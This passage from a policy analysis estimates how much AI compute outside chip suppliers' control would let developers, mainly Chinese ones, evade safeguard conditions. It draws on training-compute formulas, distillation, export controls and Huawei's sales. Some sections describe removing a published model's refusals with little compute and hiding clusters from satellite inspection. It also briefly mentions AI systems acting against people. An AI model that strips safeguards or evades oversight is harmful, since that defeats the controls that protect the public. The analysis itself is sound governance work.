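years behind = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain × yearly growth of the follower's compute)

| Leader's compute advantage | Threefold efficiency gains, follower's compute constant | Threefold gains, follower's compute growing fivefold | Tenfold gains, follower's compute growing fivefold |
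|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 25 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 50 times | 43 months | 17 months | 12 months |

The delay grows logarithmically with the leader's advantage, so multiplying that advantage by five adds only 5 to 18 months. The delay also depends heavily on how fast the follower's compute grows, so a developer limited to a slowly growing pool of chips would face a delay closer to those in the first column.

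The formula still predicts a longer delay than the one observed. According to the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), K3 narrowed the gap from more than a year to about four months. With a 50-fold disadvantage, even the most favourable case in the table gives twelve months. Perhaps the models that K3 matched took much less compute than the largest run of 2026, or Moonshot trained K3 on more text than analysts assume. Moonshot may also have had help from its competitors' models.

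### Distillation

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can save a lot of computing power. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of the compute used to train the original. But DistilBERT's developers had full access to the original model, while a company that distils a rival's model usually sees only the text it produces.

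In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Reuters reported in November that one US official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July.

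Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3. 佘 reports that the company attributes the improvement to its own designs, including a new optimiser (which controls how training adjusts the weights) and a way of relating tokens to one another that needs less computation. A lab can use both better architecture and distillation, so the denial doesn't rule out that Moonshot did.

No one has published a good estimate of how much distillation contributes, but it seems to replace little of the pre-training. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. At 5,000 tokens each, a generous guess, that would be 65 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 35 trillion used to pre-train LongCat-2.0. Such data is more valuable in post-training, where a modest number of good examples can teach a model to work through a difficult task. It could also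 let a follower skip many of the experiments that take up most of a leader's research budget.

If distillation were the main cause of Chinese progress, better defences against it should slow that progress. Anthropic strengthened its defences in 2026, and Chinese companies then released no major new flagship model for more than two months, which some observers took as proof that distillation was the main cause. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro ended the lull in October, and 佘 treats it as the clearest counterexample. But Moonshot could have collected Claude's outputs before the defences improved, or distilled another company's model.

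## How much compute beyond suppliers' control is enough to defeat safeguard conditions?

About 1 million H100e outside suppliers' control would let one developer carry out a 10²⁶-FLOP training run, if it had a twentieth of those chips for a year. That run would use roughly four times the estimated training compute of Kimi K3. The pool of such chips has already passed that size, with about 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025 and probably about 3.3 million a year later. To repeat the largest run of 2026, a developer with the same share would need a pool of about 14 million H100e.

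No published work seems to answer the question directly. Barnett, who studied how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, concluded that nobody knows how much hardware proliferation would be too much. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, lists a related quantity, breakout time, as an open question. Breakout time is how long a country would need to carry out prohibited AI work in secret.

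*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. It examines treaties that would limit AI training and defines an "enforcement breaking point" as the level of compute at which a policy stops working. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips, inspectors will lose the ability to find hidden clusters while they can still track new chips and monitor known ones. But they leave open how much compute is dangerous. The four treaty proposals they compare would cap a single training run at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

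### Three tests

The answer depends partly on what "enough" means. Under a fixed-danger test, compute outside suppliers' control is enough if someone can use it to train a model that gives serious help with an attack, however far that model trails the best models. Under a keeping-up test, it must keep a developer within a stated number of months of the frontier. Under a bargaining test, it must be good enough that a developer would refuse better chips that come with safeguards.

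The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, draws a similar line between "frontier targets" and "fixed-capability targets". Finding out who is close to building the most advanced AI is a frontier target, and a government can do it by watching the few largest clusters. If the government instead wants to stop a novice from making smallpox, it has to restrict a fixed level of ability, and the cost of reaching that level falls every year. Safeguards against misuse mostly concern fixed levels of ability, so the fixed-danger test matters most for supply conditions.

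### From a training run to a pool of chips

The size of pool that a training run requires depends on six quantities:

P = C × m ÷ (u × p × T × s)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value used here |
|---|---|---|
| P | Pool needed, in H100e | The result |
| C | Operations in the final training run | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP |
| m | All research compute, as a multiple of the final run | 5 |
| u | Utilisation, after time lost to failures | 0.3 |
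| p | Speed of one H100 | 10¹⁵ operations per second |
| T | Time available | One year, or 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds |
| s | Share of the pool that one developer can use for research | 5% |

A project whose final training run uses 10²⁶ FLOP needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. One H100 at 30% utilisation performs about 9.5 × 10²¹ operations in a year, so the developer needs about 53,000 H100s to finish in a year. If those chips are 5% of the pool, the pool holds about 1.1 million.

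| Final run | Comparable to | One developer needs | Pool needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | LongCat-2.0 | 5,300 H100e | 0.1 million H100e |
| 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Estimate for Kimi K3 | 13,000 | 0.25 million |
| 10²⁶ | Ten LongCat-2.0 runs | 53,000 | 1.1 million |
| 10²⁷ | Slightly less than the largest run of 2026 | 530,000 | 11 million |

On the same assumptions, the 1.8 million H100e of late 2025 could support a final run of about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and today's 3.3 million could support one of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

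These inputs are illustrative, but the results fit the one large case on record. If Meituan used Ascend 910Bs, its 50,000 chips equal about 17,000 H100e. At the roughly 20% utilisation its figures imply, the formula gives about six months for a whole project of LongCat-2.0's size. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the final run took about 33 days, which would be about a fifth of that time.

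The developer's share of the pool is the weakest assumption. No Chinese developer is known to have as much as 5% of the pool in Chinese-made chips. Meituan's cluster was about 1% of the unconditioned pool at the end of 2025, and DeepSeek's planned 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, about 80,000 H100e, would be 2.4% of today's pool. But a developer could get well past 5% if Beijing directed chips to it, and OpenAI used almost 9% of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

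Utilisation is probably too high for Chinese chips as well. Huawei's own figure of 30% leaves out time lost to failures, and ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips deliver everything their specifications promise. For a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the two assumptions change the pool needed as follows:

| One developer's share | 30% utilisation | 20% utilisation | 10% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.3 million H100e | 7.9 million | 16 million |
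| 5% | 1.1 million | 1.6 million | 3.2 million |
| 20% | 0.26 million | 0.4 million | 0.8 million |

Today's pool is large enough in every case except those in the top row. So for a run of this size, how China divides its chips matters more than how many it has. If the government gave one national project a fifth of the pool, that project could almost repeat the largest run of 2026 within a year at 30% utilisation.

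To defeat safeguard conditions, the chips beyond suppliers' control have to work together, which is hard when they come from different makers or sit in small clusters in many cities. Better methods for training across distant sites would make this easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) already treats combining many separate 5,000-chip clusters as a likely concern.

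The research multiple could be higher or lower than 5. That figure is based on Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, who put the final run at a fifth of a project's compute or less. The spending shares Denain and Wu calculated imply a multiple of about 10 for OpenAI and 4 for MiniMax. A follower that copies a known design may need a smaller multiple, and halving the multiple halves the pool of compute needed.

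### Fixed danger

No one knows how many operations it takes to train a dangerous model, and the number probably differs between kinds of attack. The best public evidence is on hacking, because the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two kinds of test. In one, the model has to build a working attack from a known software flaw. In the other, it has to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps.

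K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the US models best at hacking, according to NIST. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports a wider gap on harder work. In 41 tasks on the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never made the target run code of the attacker's choosing, while the best comparison models did so in 20 on average. The testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards, so the results compare the models' abilities, not what the public can get from each. They gave K3 only some of the usual tests, which makes its overall score less certain.

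If K3's level counts as serious help, the pool has been large enough to meet the fixed-danger test for some time, because a project of K3's estimated size needs only 250,000 H100e. The pool is not yet large enough if serious help means matching the best US models of 2026.

In biology, the relevant level may be lower. Toner quotes OpenAI's report on its Deep Research system, which described the company's models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI released Deep Research in early 2025 and has not published its training compute. If it took 10²⁶ FLOP and efficiency triples each year, a developer could match it at the end of 2026 with about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would require a pool of about 140,000 H100e, less than a twentieth of the present pool.

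The same trend will bring the best models of 2026 within reach. The table compares the pool needed to match the year's largest training run, estimated at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, with the lowest projection for the unconditioned pool. That projection assumes that smuggling stops and Chinese chipmakers have only domestic HBM.

| End of year | Pool needed, threefold gains | Pool needed, tenfold gains | Projected pool |
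|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 14 million H100e | 14 million | 3.3 million |
| 2027 | 4.6 million | 1.4 million | 3.9 million |
| 2028 | 1.5 million | 0.14 million | 5.4 million |

If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the pool of compute outside suppliers' control becomes large enough to defeat safeguard conditions after a little over a year. If it improves tenfold a year, this takes about seven months. These times rise to about nineteen and ten months if Chinese chips do only half as much useful work as the formula assumes. Growth in Chinese chip production hardly affects the timing. Most of the change comes from the decline in the compute needed for training, which supply conditions cannot stop.

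Attackers may also need less training compute than these totals suggest. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a user can get more from a modest model by giving it far more compute when it runs. This has limits, since a model like GPT-4 could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal running compute. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that developers are quickly compressing advanced abilities into small models, and that several kinds of harmful campaign need only modest compute.

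Passing the test means only that somebody could train such a model outside suppliers' control. A developer might still add safeguards for its own reasons.

### Keeping up

A developer one year behind the frontier has to match the model the leader trained a year ago, and can use another year's improvements in methods to do it. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves threefold a year, each year of delay divides the compute needed by 15. The same formula gives the pool of compute that would keep one developer within a chosen number of years of the leader.

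| Months behind | Pool needed in 2026 | Pool needed in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.5 million H100e | 89 million |
| 12 | 0.9 million | 23 million |
| 18 | 0.24 million | 5.9 million |
| 24 | 0.06 million | 1.5 million |

Today's 3.3 million H100e is almost enough to keep a developer within six months of the frontier. In 2028, with a projected pool of 5.4 to 9.7 million, the same developer would be 16 to 18 months behind. Keeping up with the frontier therefore becomes harder over time, even though reaching a fixed level of dangerous capability becomes easier.

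This result does not depend much on fivefold growth. If the largest run grew only threefold a year after 2026, the developer would still be 14 to 17 months behind in 2028. If the largest run stopped growing altogether, the developer would be four to ten months behind.

Measured gaps are smaller, but they describe developers with access to more than the unconditioned pool. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. NIST explains that CAISI combined results from many tests using a method based on item response theory, which estimates question difficulty and model ability together. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind in December. Both developers seem to have relied on Nvidia chips, some possibly rented.

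Whether an eighteen-month lag matters depends on the ability in question. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a leader whose training budget grows exponentially with a developer whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips and methods. If performance has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test, both developers eventually approach it and the gap disappears. If performance has no limit, the gap disappears only when performance grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is training compute. Raising compute from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP increases log(log C) by only about 2%.

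The same ability can fall on either side of this line, depending on how people value it. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two programmers. One gives a model tasks that would take a few hours and wants correct code. Performance on those tasks cannot rise above 100%, so this programmer eventually has no reason to pay for the leader's model. The other wants the model to work alone for as long as possible and will always prefer one that can handle a longer task, so this programmer always has a reason to pay for the leader's model.

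Attacks probably divide in a similar way. Making a known pathogen is a definite goal, so once a model can provide the missing help, a better one adds little. But breaking into a well-defended network is a contest with a defender who can use a newer model to find the flaws first. An attacker with an eighteen-month-old model may do badly there but succeed against the many organisations that don't update their software.

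### Bargaining

A developer has reason to refuse chips that come with safeguard conditions if the burden of the safeguards outweighs the value of the chips. Both can change, so there is no fixed amount of compute beyond suppliers' control at which refusing starts to make sense.

Suppose a Chinese developer has 50,000 H100e of its own and could rent another 150,000 if it accepted safeguards on all its models. The offer would quadruple its compute, which is worth about six months of progress at the 15-fold yearly rate used above. If the developer later had 150,000 H100e of its own, the same offer would only double its compute and be worth about three months. It might then refuse terms it would once have accepted, even though it was still far behind the leaders.

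Some safeguards seem to burden developers so little that suppliers would not have to bargain hard for them. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to keep the model's general programming skills. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company did not want its published weights to give anyone more hacking ability than the best existing models offered. No chip supplier is known to have required this. China had proposed controls on exports of some AI hacking tools about a week earlier, so Moonshot may have been thinking of its own government, its reputation or both.

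Moonshot would lose much more from a condition that barred it from publishing its weights, because developers around the world use its models by downloading them. It could also refuse because it fears losing the chips later or because Beijing pressures it to.

### When a developer publishes the weights

Once anyone publishes the weights of a capable model, others can remove its safeguards, whichever chips the developer used to train it. This limits what conditions on chip supply can achieve, even if they cover all compute.

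A published model may have little protection to begin with. The British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive operations, and TechInformed reports that Moonshot then released the weights. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up about 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once thousands of people have copied them, no supplier or government can recall every copy.

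Publishing a model's weights also sharply reduces the number of chips an attacker needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* states that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. For K3, 1% would be about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which 100 H100s could complete in about three months. An attacker with K3's weights would therefore need about 100 chips, rather than the 13,000 it would take to train such a model in a year. Removing a model's refusals usually takes far less compute than that.

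A supply condition could forbid developers from publishing models above a certain level of ability, or require them to leave dangerous material out of the training data first, as Moonshot did. Leaving the material out should protect better than training a model to refuse, because an attacker has to teach the model something new, though someone with the right data and enough chips could still try.

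The condition would have to bind American developers too. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model in December 2026, and a lack of leverage over chips does not explain that release. China's developers have been especially keen on open weights, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think this is helping to close the gap with the United States.

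Open weights also change how the tests relate to one another. If a developer trains a model on unconditioned chips and keeps it private, an attacker has to get access through that developer. Publishing the weights gives everyone the most dangerous abilities that the pool of unconditioned chips can produce.

### Do compute totals predict danger?

The formula gives the number of operations a developer could perform, which only roughly indicates what the resulting model could do. Regulators' compute thresholds have the same limitation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶.

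In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that nobody had justified either number and that such thresholds were likely to fail. Better data and training methods let small models beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Hooker also thought researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. She preferred a threshold that moves with each year's models and an index combining several measures of risk.

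Later models support part of this criticism. Many commentators called Kimi K3 a frontier-class model, but Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that its pre-training used only about a quarter as much compute as the US order's threshold.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, replied that Hooker had misjudged the thresholds' purpose. They defend compute as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training begins, a cloud company can check it, and using less compute with the same methods usually produces a weaker model. Other measures, such as tests of dangerous abilities, are closer to the risk but harder to apply early. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude proxy and think regulators should use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs.

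Their defence is convincing for a filter, because a harmless model that crosses the line only has to go through some testing and paperwork. But a supplier that lets small developers stay outside the scheme is assuming that models below the line are safe, and Hooker's objection is much more serious there. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's ability as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. With a 20-fold gain, the pool needed to reach the ability of a 10²⁶-FLOP model would fall from 1.1 million H100e to about 53,000. The higher estimates of yearly efficiency already include some of this gain, so adding all of it to them would count that part twice.

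A fixed compute threshold would also create more work for suppliers as more models exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028 developers will have trained 165 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 with more than 10²⁶. Raising the threshold to keep the workload manageable would exempt increasingly capable models.

### What a delay is worth

Supply conditions that cannot permanently keep a dangerous ability out of reach may still delay its spread. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. During that time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and helping power grid operators and hospitals improve their security.

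*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the developers with the most compute can use their lead to build countermeasures. In software security, for instance, a company could use the newest model to find and fix flaws before anyone can exploit them with weaker models.

Toner supports limited efforts to lengthen the buffer but opposes trying to stop the spread indefinitely. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and that governments could enforce the rules only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. In *Societal Adaptation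 to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also expect that controlling who develops advanced AI will become less feasible as developers multiply, and warn that such control blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

On the figures above, a lack of chips would keep a developer outside the scheme from matching the best models of 2026 for seven to nineteen months. That could be enough time to fix the most important flaws in widely used software, but it is short for building vaccine factories or replacing old power grid equipment. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too brief, especially if several new threats arrive together.

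For now, open-weight models probably limit defenders' buffer more than chips outside suppliers' control do. The best open-weight model trails the frontier by about three months in general capability and by six or seven months in hacking. As long as developers can train on suppliers' chips and then publish the weights, defenders have only those few months, however much compute is outside suppliers' control. Supply conditions would lengthen the buffer only if they also restricted the publication of weights.

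Some researchers doubt that defence can succeed even with more time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that some technologies favour the attacker, possibly including biological weapons, and that in other fields defenders may eventually win but suffer badly first. They are most concerned about AI systems that act against people without any human attacker. Toner's argument does not cover this danger, and she is much less confident that societies could adapt to it.

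### A limit of sixteen chips

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draw a far stricter conclusion from the same uncertainty. Their draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 equivalents together outside a monitored facility (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025).

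At 30% utilisation, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about 24 days but would need more than six years to reach 10²⁴. The chip limit would therefore prevent a small hidden cluster from completing a prohibited run in any useful time, but the cluster could still do some training that the treaty would normally monitor. Today's unconditioned pool is large enough for more than 200,000 clusters of that size.

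Unlike a supply condition, the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It sets low limits because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. It would also restrict research into better training methods. Otherwise, if training efficiency tripled each year, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third the size of the previous year's to prevent the same abilities. A supply condition does not restrict this research, so its protection against any given danger weakens over time.

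Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips will still matter once newer ones outnumber them, because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. The same applies to supply conditions, since the pool of chips not subject to them keeps growing even while its share of world compute falls.

A treaty would at least give inspectors authority to look for the chips, but they might not find them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually reveal a site with about 10,000 H100e, because it draws around 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. They cite an image classifier that, in its test, detected every data centre above 10 megawatts and none below. By the formula, a year-long project to train a model of LongCat-2.0's size needs only 5,300 H100e, so it could fit in a building that satellites would probably miss. A project with a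 final run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need ten times as many, but a government could try to conceal them by dividing them among about ten sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says a state could probably hide each cluster of 5,000.

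## Would safeguard conditions drive developers to Chinese chips, and could Beijing set its own?

US restrictions have pushed Chinese buyers towards Huawei, but Huawei already can't make enough AI chips for its customers, so more demand would add little to its output over the next few years. Safeguard conditions should drive away fewer developers than a ban does, as long as developers who meet them can count on keeping access. US policy has given no such assurance, and Beijing limits purchases of Nvidia chips for its own reasons. Beijing has legal authority over nearly all the compute that US-aligned suppliers have lost control of, and could require safeguards for it.

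### The dispute over export controls

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the best-known critic of the chip controls. According to the Associated Press's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), he said that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls and that its Chinese competitors have since become "giants". Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes an April interview in which he called giving up that market "a disservice to our country". Huang argued in written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

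On this view, a ban helps Huawei because customers who can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead, which funds its next chips. These customers also adapt their software to Huawei's chips and report faults, which makes it easier for the next customer to switch. Nvidia has a large financial interest in this argument, since China provided 20–25% of its revenue before the controls, according to McGuire.

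McGuire replies that Huawei lacks chipmaking machines and memory, not customers. Extra orders can't give SMIC better lithography machines. McGuire also calculated that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, Chinese factories couldn't make as much computing power in a single year until 2028 or 2029.

Huang objects to limits on selling finished chips, while McGuire's reply depends mainly on limits on selling chipmaking machines and memory. A government could allow more chip sales to China and still block sales of the machines.

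### What happened to Nvidia and Huawei in China

The market research firm IDC has counted both companies' shipments. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* reports the figures for 2025, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports those for 2026.

| Period | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 1.2 million | Over 300,000 |
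| All of 2025 | 2.2 million (55%) | 812,000 (20%) |
| First half of 2026 | 678,000 (34%) | 572,000 (28%) |

Between the two half-years, Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 chips and Huawei's rose by up to 270,000. Nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks also sold more. This fits Huang's account, but US controls weren't the only cause. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) also mentions Beijing's promotion of Chinese chips and the approvals that Chinese companies need to import Nvidia's.

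Huawei's pricing supports McGuire's argument. The company raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60%, and The Straits Times reports that limited production capacity keeps it from meeting demand. Huawei would therefore sell about as many chips this year with or without more customers. Its total revenue grew 22% in 2024, to 862 billion yuan, according to its annual report, but that is a poor test of either argument because most of it came from network equipment and phones.

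Long-term contracts with the memory maker CXMT are better evidence that demand can expand Chinese supply. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham report that ByteDance signed a $7 billion agreement with CXMT, which already had a long-term deal with Tencent. Guaranteed sales make it less risky to build factories. But poor yields limit CXMT's HBM output, and the company, valued at roughly 500 billion yuan on its stock-market debut, was not short of money. If the two contracts are for ordinary memory, they could tie up production lines that CXMT might otherwise convert to HBM. The worldwide memory shortage also gave ByteDance a reason to sign regardless of US export rules.

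Huang's argument is stronger on software. Developers such as Meituan and DeepSeek can adapt their software to Chinese chips without new lithography machines. If that work closed the gap in training efficiency between Ascends and Nvidia chips of the same rated speed, Huawei's installed chips could do 60% to 100% more training.

McGuire is probably right about how many chips China can make through 2028, and Huang has a point about how useful those chips will become. After 2030, if China makes its own advanced lithography machines, years of guaranteed demand may also affect how many chips it can make.

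Even if Huang is right, selling chips outright is a poor way to preserve the leverage behind supply conditions. Each H200 sold to a Chinese buyer adds 1 H100e to the pool of compute outside those conditions. The sale shrinks that pool only if it later prevents more than 1 H100e of Chinese production, which is unlikely while Huawei sells all it can make. Renting out chips competes with Huawei for the same customers, but the supplier keeps the hardware.

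### Beijing's curbs on Nvidia chips

Nvidia's sales in China now depend on Beijing as well as Washington. After the US let Nvidia resume H20 sales in July 2025, Chinese authorities told companies to stop ordering Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware. They acted after US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick talked about getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology. President Trump allowed sales of the much faster H200 in December, but Beijing took several months to permit orders and then allowed them only for particular institutions and uses.

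About 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong in early November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei is expected to make this year. Letting them in would raise the unconditioned pool from about 3.3 million H100e to 3.9 million.

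Two weeks later Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation there in the quarter ending 25 October. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That was a reasonable reading in December 2025, but it fits later events less well. Washington offered a chip with more than six times the H20's processing power, and Beijing still held back most of the shipments, though Beijing might be holding out for Blackwells.

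Industrial policy explains more of the pattern. AsiaOne cites a report in The Information that Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but should favour Chinese chips for running models. Beijing seems to admit foreign chips where Chinese ones are weakest and to reserve the rest of the market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

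The companies themselves still want Nvidia's products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker model that US rules allow, with a total list price above $35 billion. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. A commentary by the Chinese technology site 快科技, *出口管制埋下伏笔* (2026), claims that companies have little interest in the H200 and now put reliable supply ahead of performance. The second claim is plausible, but the first is inconsistent with the tripled price.

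If Washington lifted its chip controls tomorrow, then, Nvidia would probably not recover its old share. Beijing would still steer buyers towards Huawei.

### A developer's choice

A developer under a ban can only look for chips elsewhere, while one under a supply condition can also add safeguards and keep using the better chips.

Take again the developer with 50,000 H100e that could rent another 150,000 and gain about six months of progress. It has to set that gain against the burden of the safeguards and the risk of losing the chips anyway:

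expected gain = (1 − p) × G − p × D − c

The developer should accept the extra chips and their safeguards when p is below (G − c) ÷ (G + D), where p is the chance of a cut-off before the chips have done any good. G is the gain if there is no such cut-off, D is the delay if the developer has to move to Chinese chips unprepared, and c is the progress lost to the safeguards. G, D and c are measured in months of progress.

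The table sets D at seven months, the time Meituan needed to complete its first training run on Chinese chips. The developer could avoid this delay by keeping a team working on Chinese chips, though this might set it back one month. The safeguard costs below are invented.

| Safeguards | Work on Chinese chips | Accept if the chance of a cut-off is below |
|---|---|---|
| Light, costing 1 month | Stops | 38% |
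| Light, costing 1 month | Continues | 67% |
| Ban on publishing weights, costing 4 months | Stops | 15% |
| Ban on publishing weights, costing 4 months | Continues | 17% |

If the safeguards are light, a developer that keeps working on Chinese chips can accept the offer even when it thinks a cut-off is more likely than not. Safeguard conditions would therefore not remove demand for Huawei's chips, since a sensible customer would accept the offer and keep preparing for a cut-off. If the safeguards are burdensome, even a small risk of a cut-off makes refusal the better choice.

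Some safeguards seem to put little burden on developers, since Moonshot chose to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability without any known demand from a chip supplier. Chinese companies have also accepted conditions on chip purchases. Washington approved ten of them to buy H200s under its licence conditions, and several took delivery, though those conditions don't cover AI models.

Fear of a cut-off is well founded. US policy on chips for Chinese companies changed direction several times between April 2025 and November 2026. The November rule on rentals depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer needs a licence however good its safeguards are. At the Senate hearing in December, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before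 the Senate Banking Committee*). A Chinese developer who heard this would put p above 15%.

The US government could lower that estimate by writing into the licence a promise of several years of access for any developer that passes the required tests. The promise would be worth less if Congress could override it, but it would still give developers something to lose by dropping their safeguards.

Beijing could forbid Chinese developers from accepting safeguard conditions, whatever the terms. Its exception for training is encouraging, because a supply condition would apply to training. But officials would have more reason to object to foreign testers examining an unreleased Chinese model than to customer screening. No supplier is known to have offered a Chinese developer the full bargain, so there's no direct evidence of how developers or Beijing would respond.

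### Huawei's sales abroad

Developers in other countries could also refuse conditions if Huawei sold them enough chips. So far, its foreign chip business consists mostly of bids. Wang (2026) reports in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that Malaysia is considering building a government AI cloud worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) on the Ascend 910C, but had announced no decision by early September. If it selected Huawei, Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to have formally chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Сизов (2026) in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*. US officials had warned against buying Huawei's chips, but a person familiar with the discussions said Malaysia saw the decision as purely commercial.

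Huawei has offered Egypt 2,008 Ascend chips, and the US State Department is putting together a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft (Stan, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, 2026). The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reports that 1,408 of the chips are Ascend 950s for training AI models in the cloud, and that the data centres would serve the armed forces, surveillance and other parts of government. Huawei's cloud chief says the company is also considering deploying Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026).

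Egypt's chips would not support a frontier developer. The 1,408 Ascend 950s equal about 700 H100e, roughly an eighth of what a developer would need to complete a project the size of LongCat-2.0 in a year. Malaysia's project could matter more. If the government spent half the project's budget on 910Cs at an assumed $25,000 each, it would get almost 10,000 chips, or about 7,600 H100e. That would be enough for a LongCat-sized project in about a year if Malaysian engineers could use the chips as efficiently as Meituan did and nobody else used them. This is an upper limit on what one developer could do, because a government cloud normally has many users.

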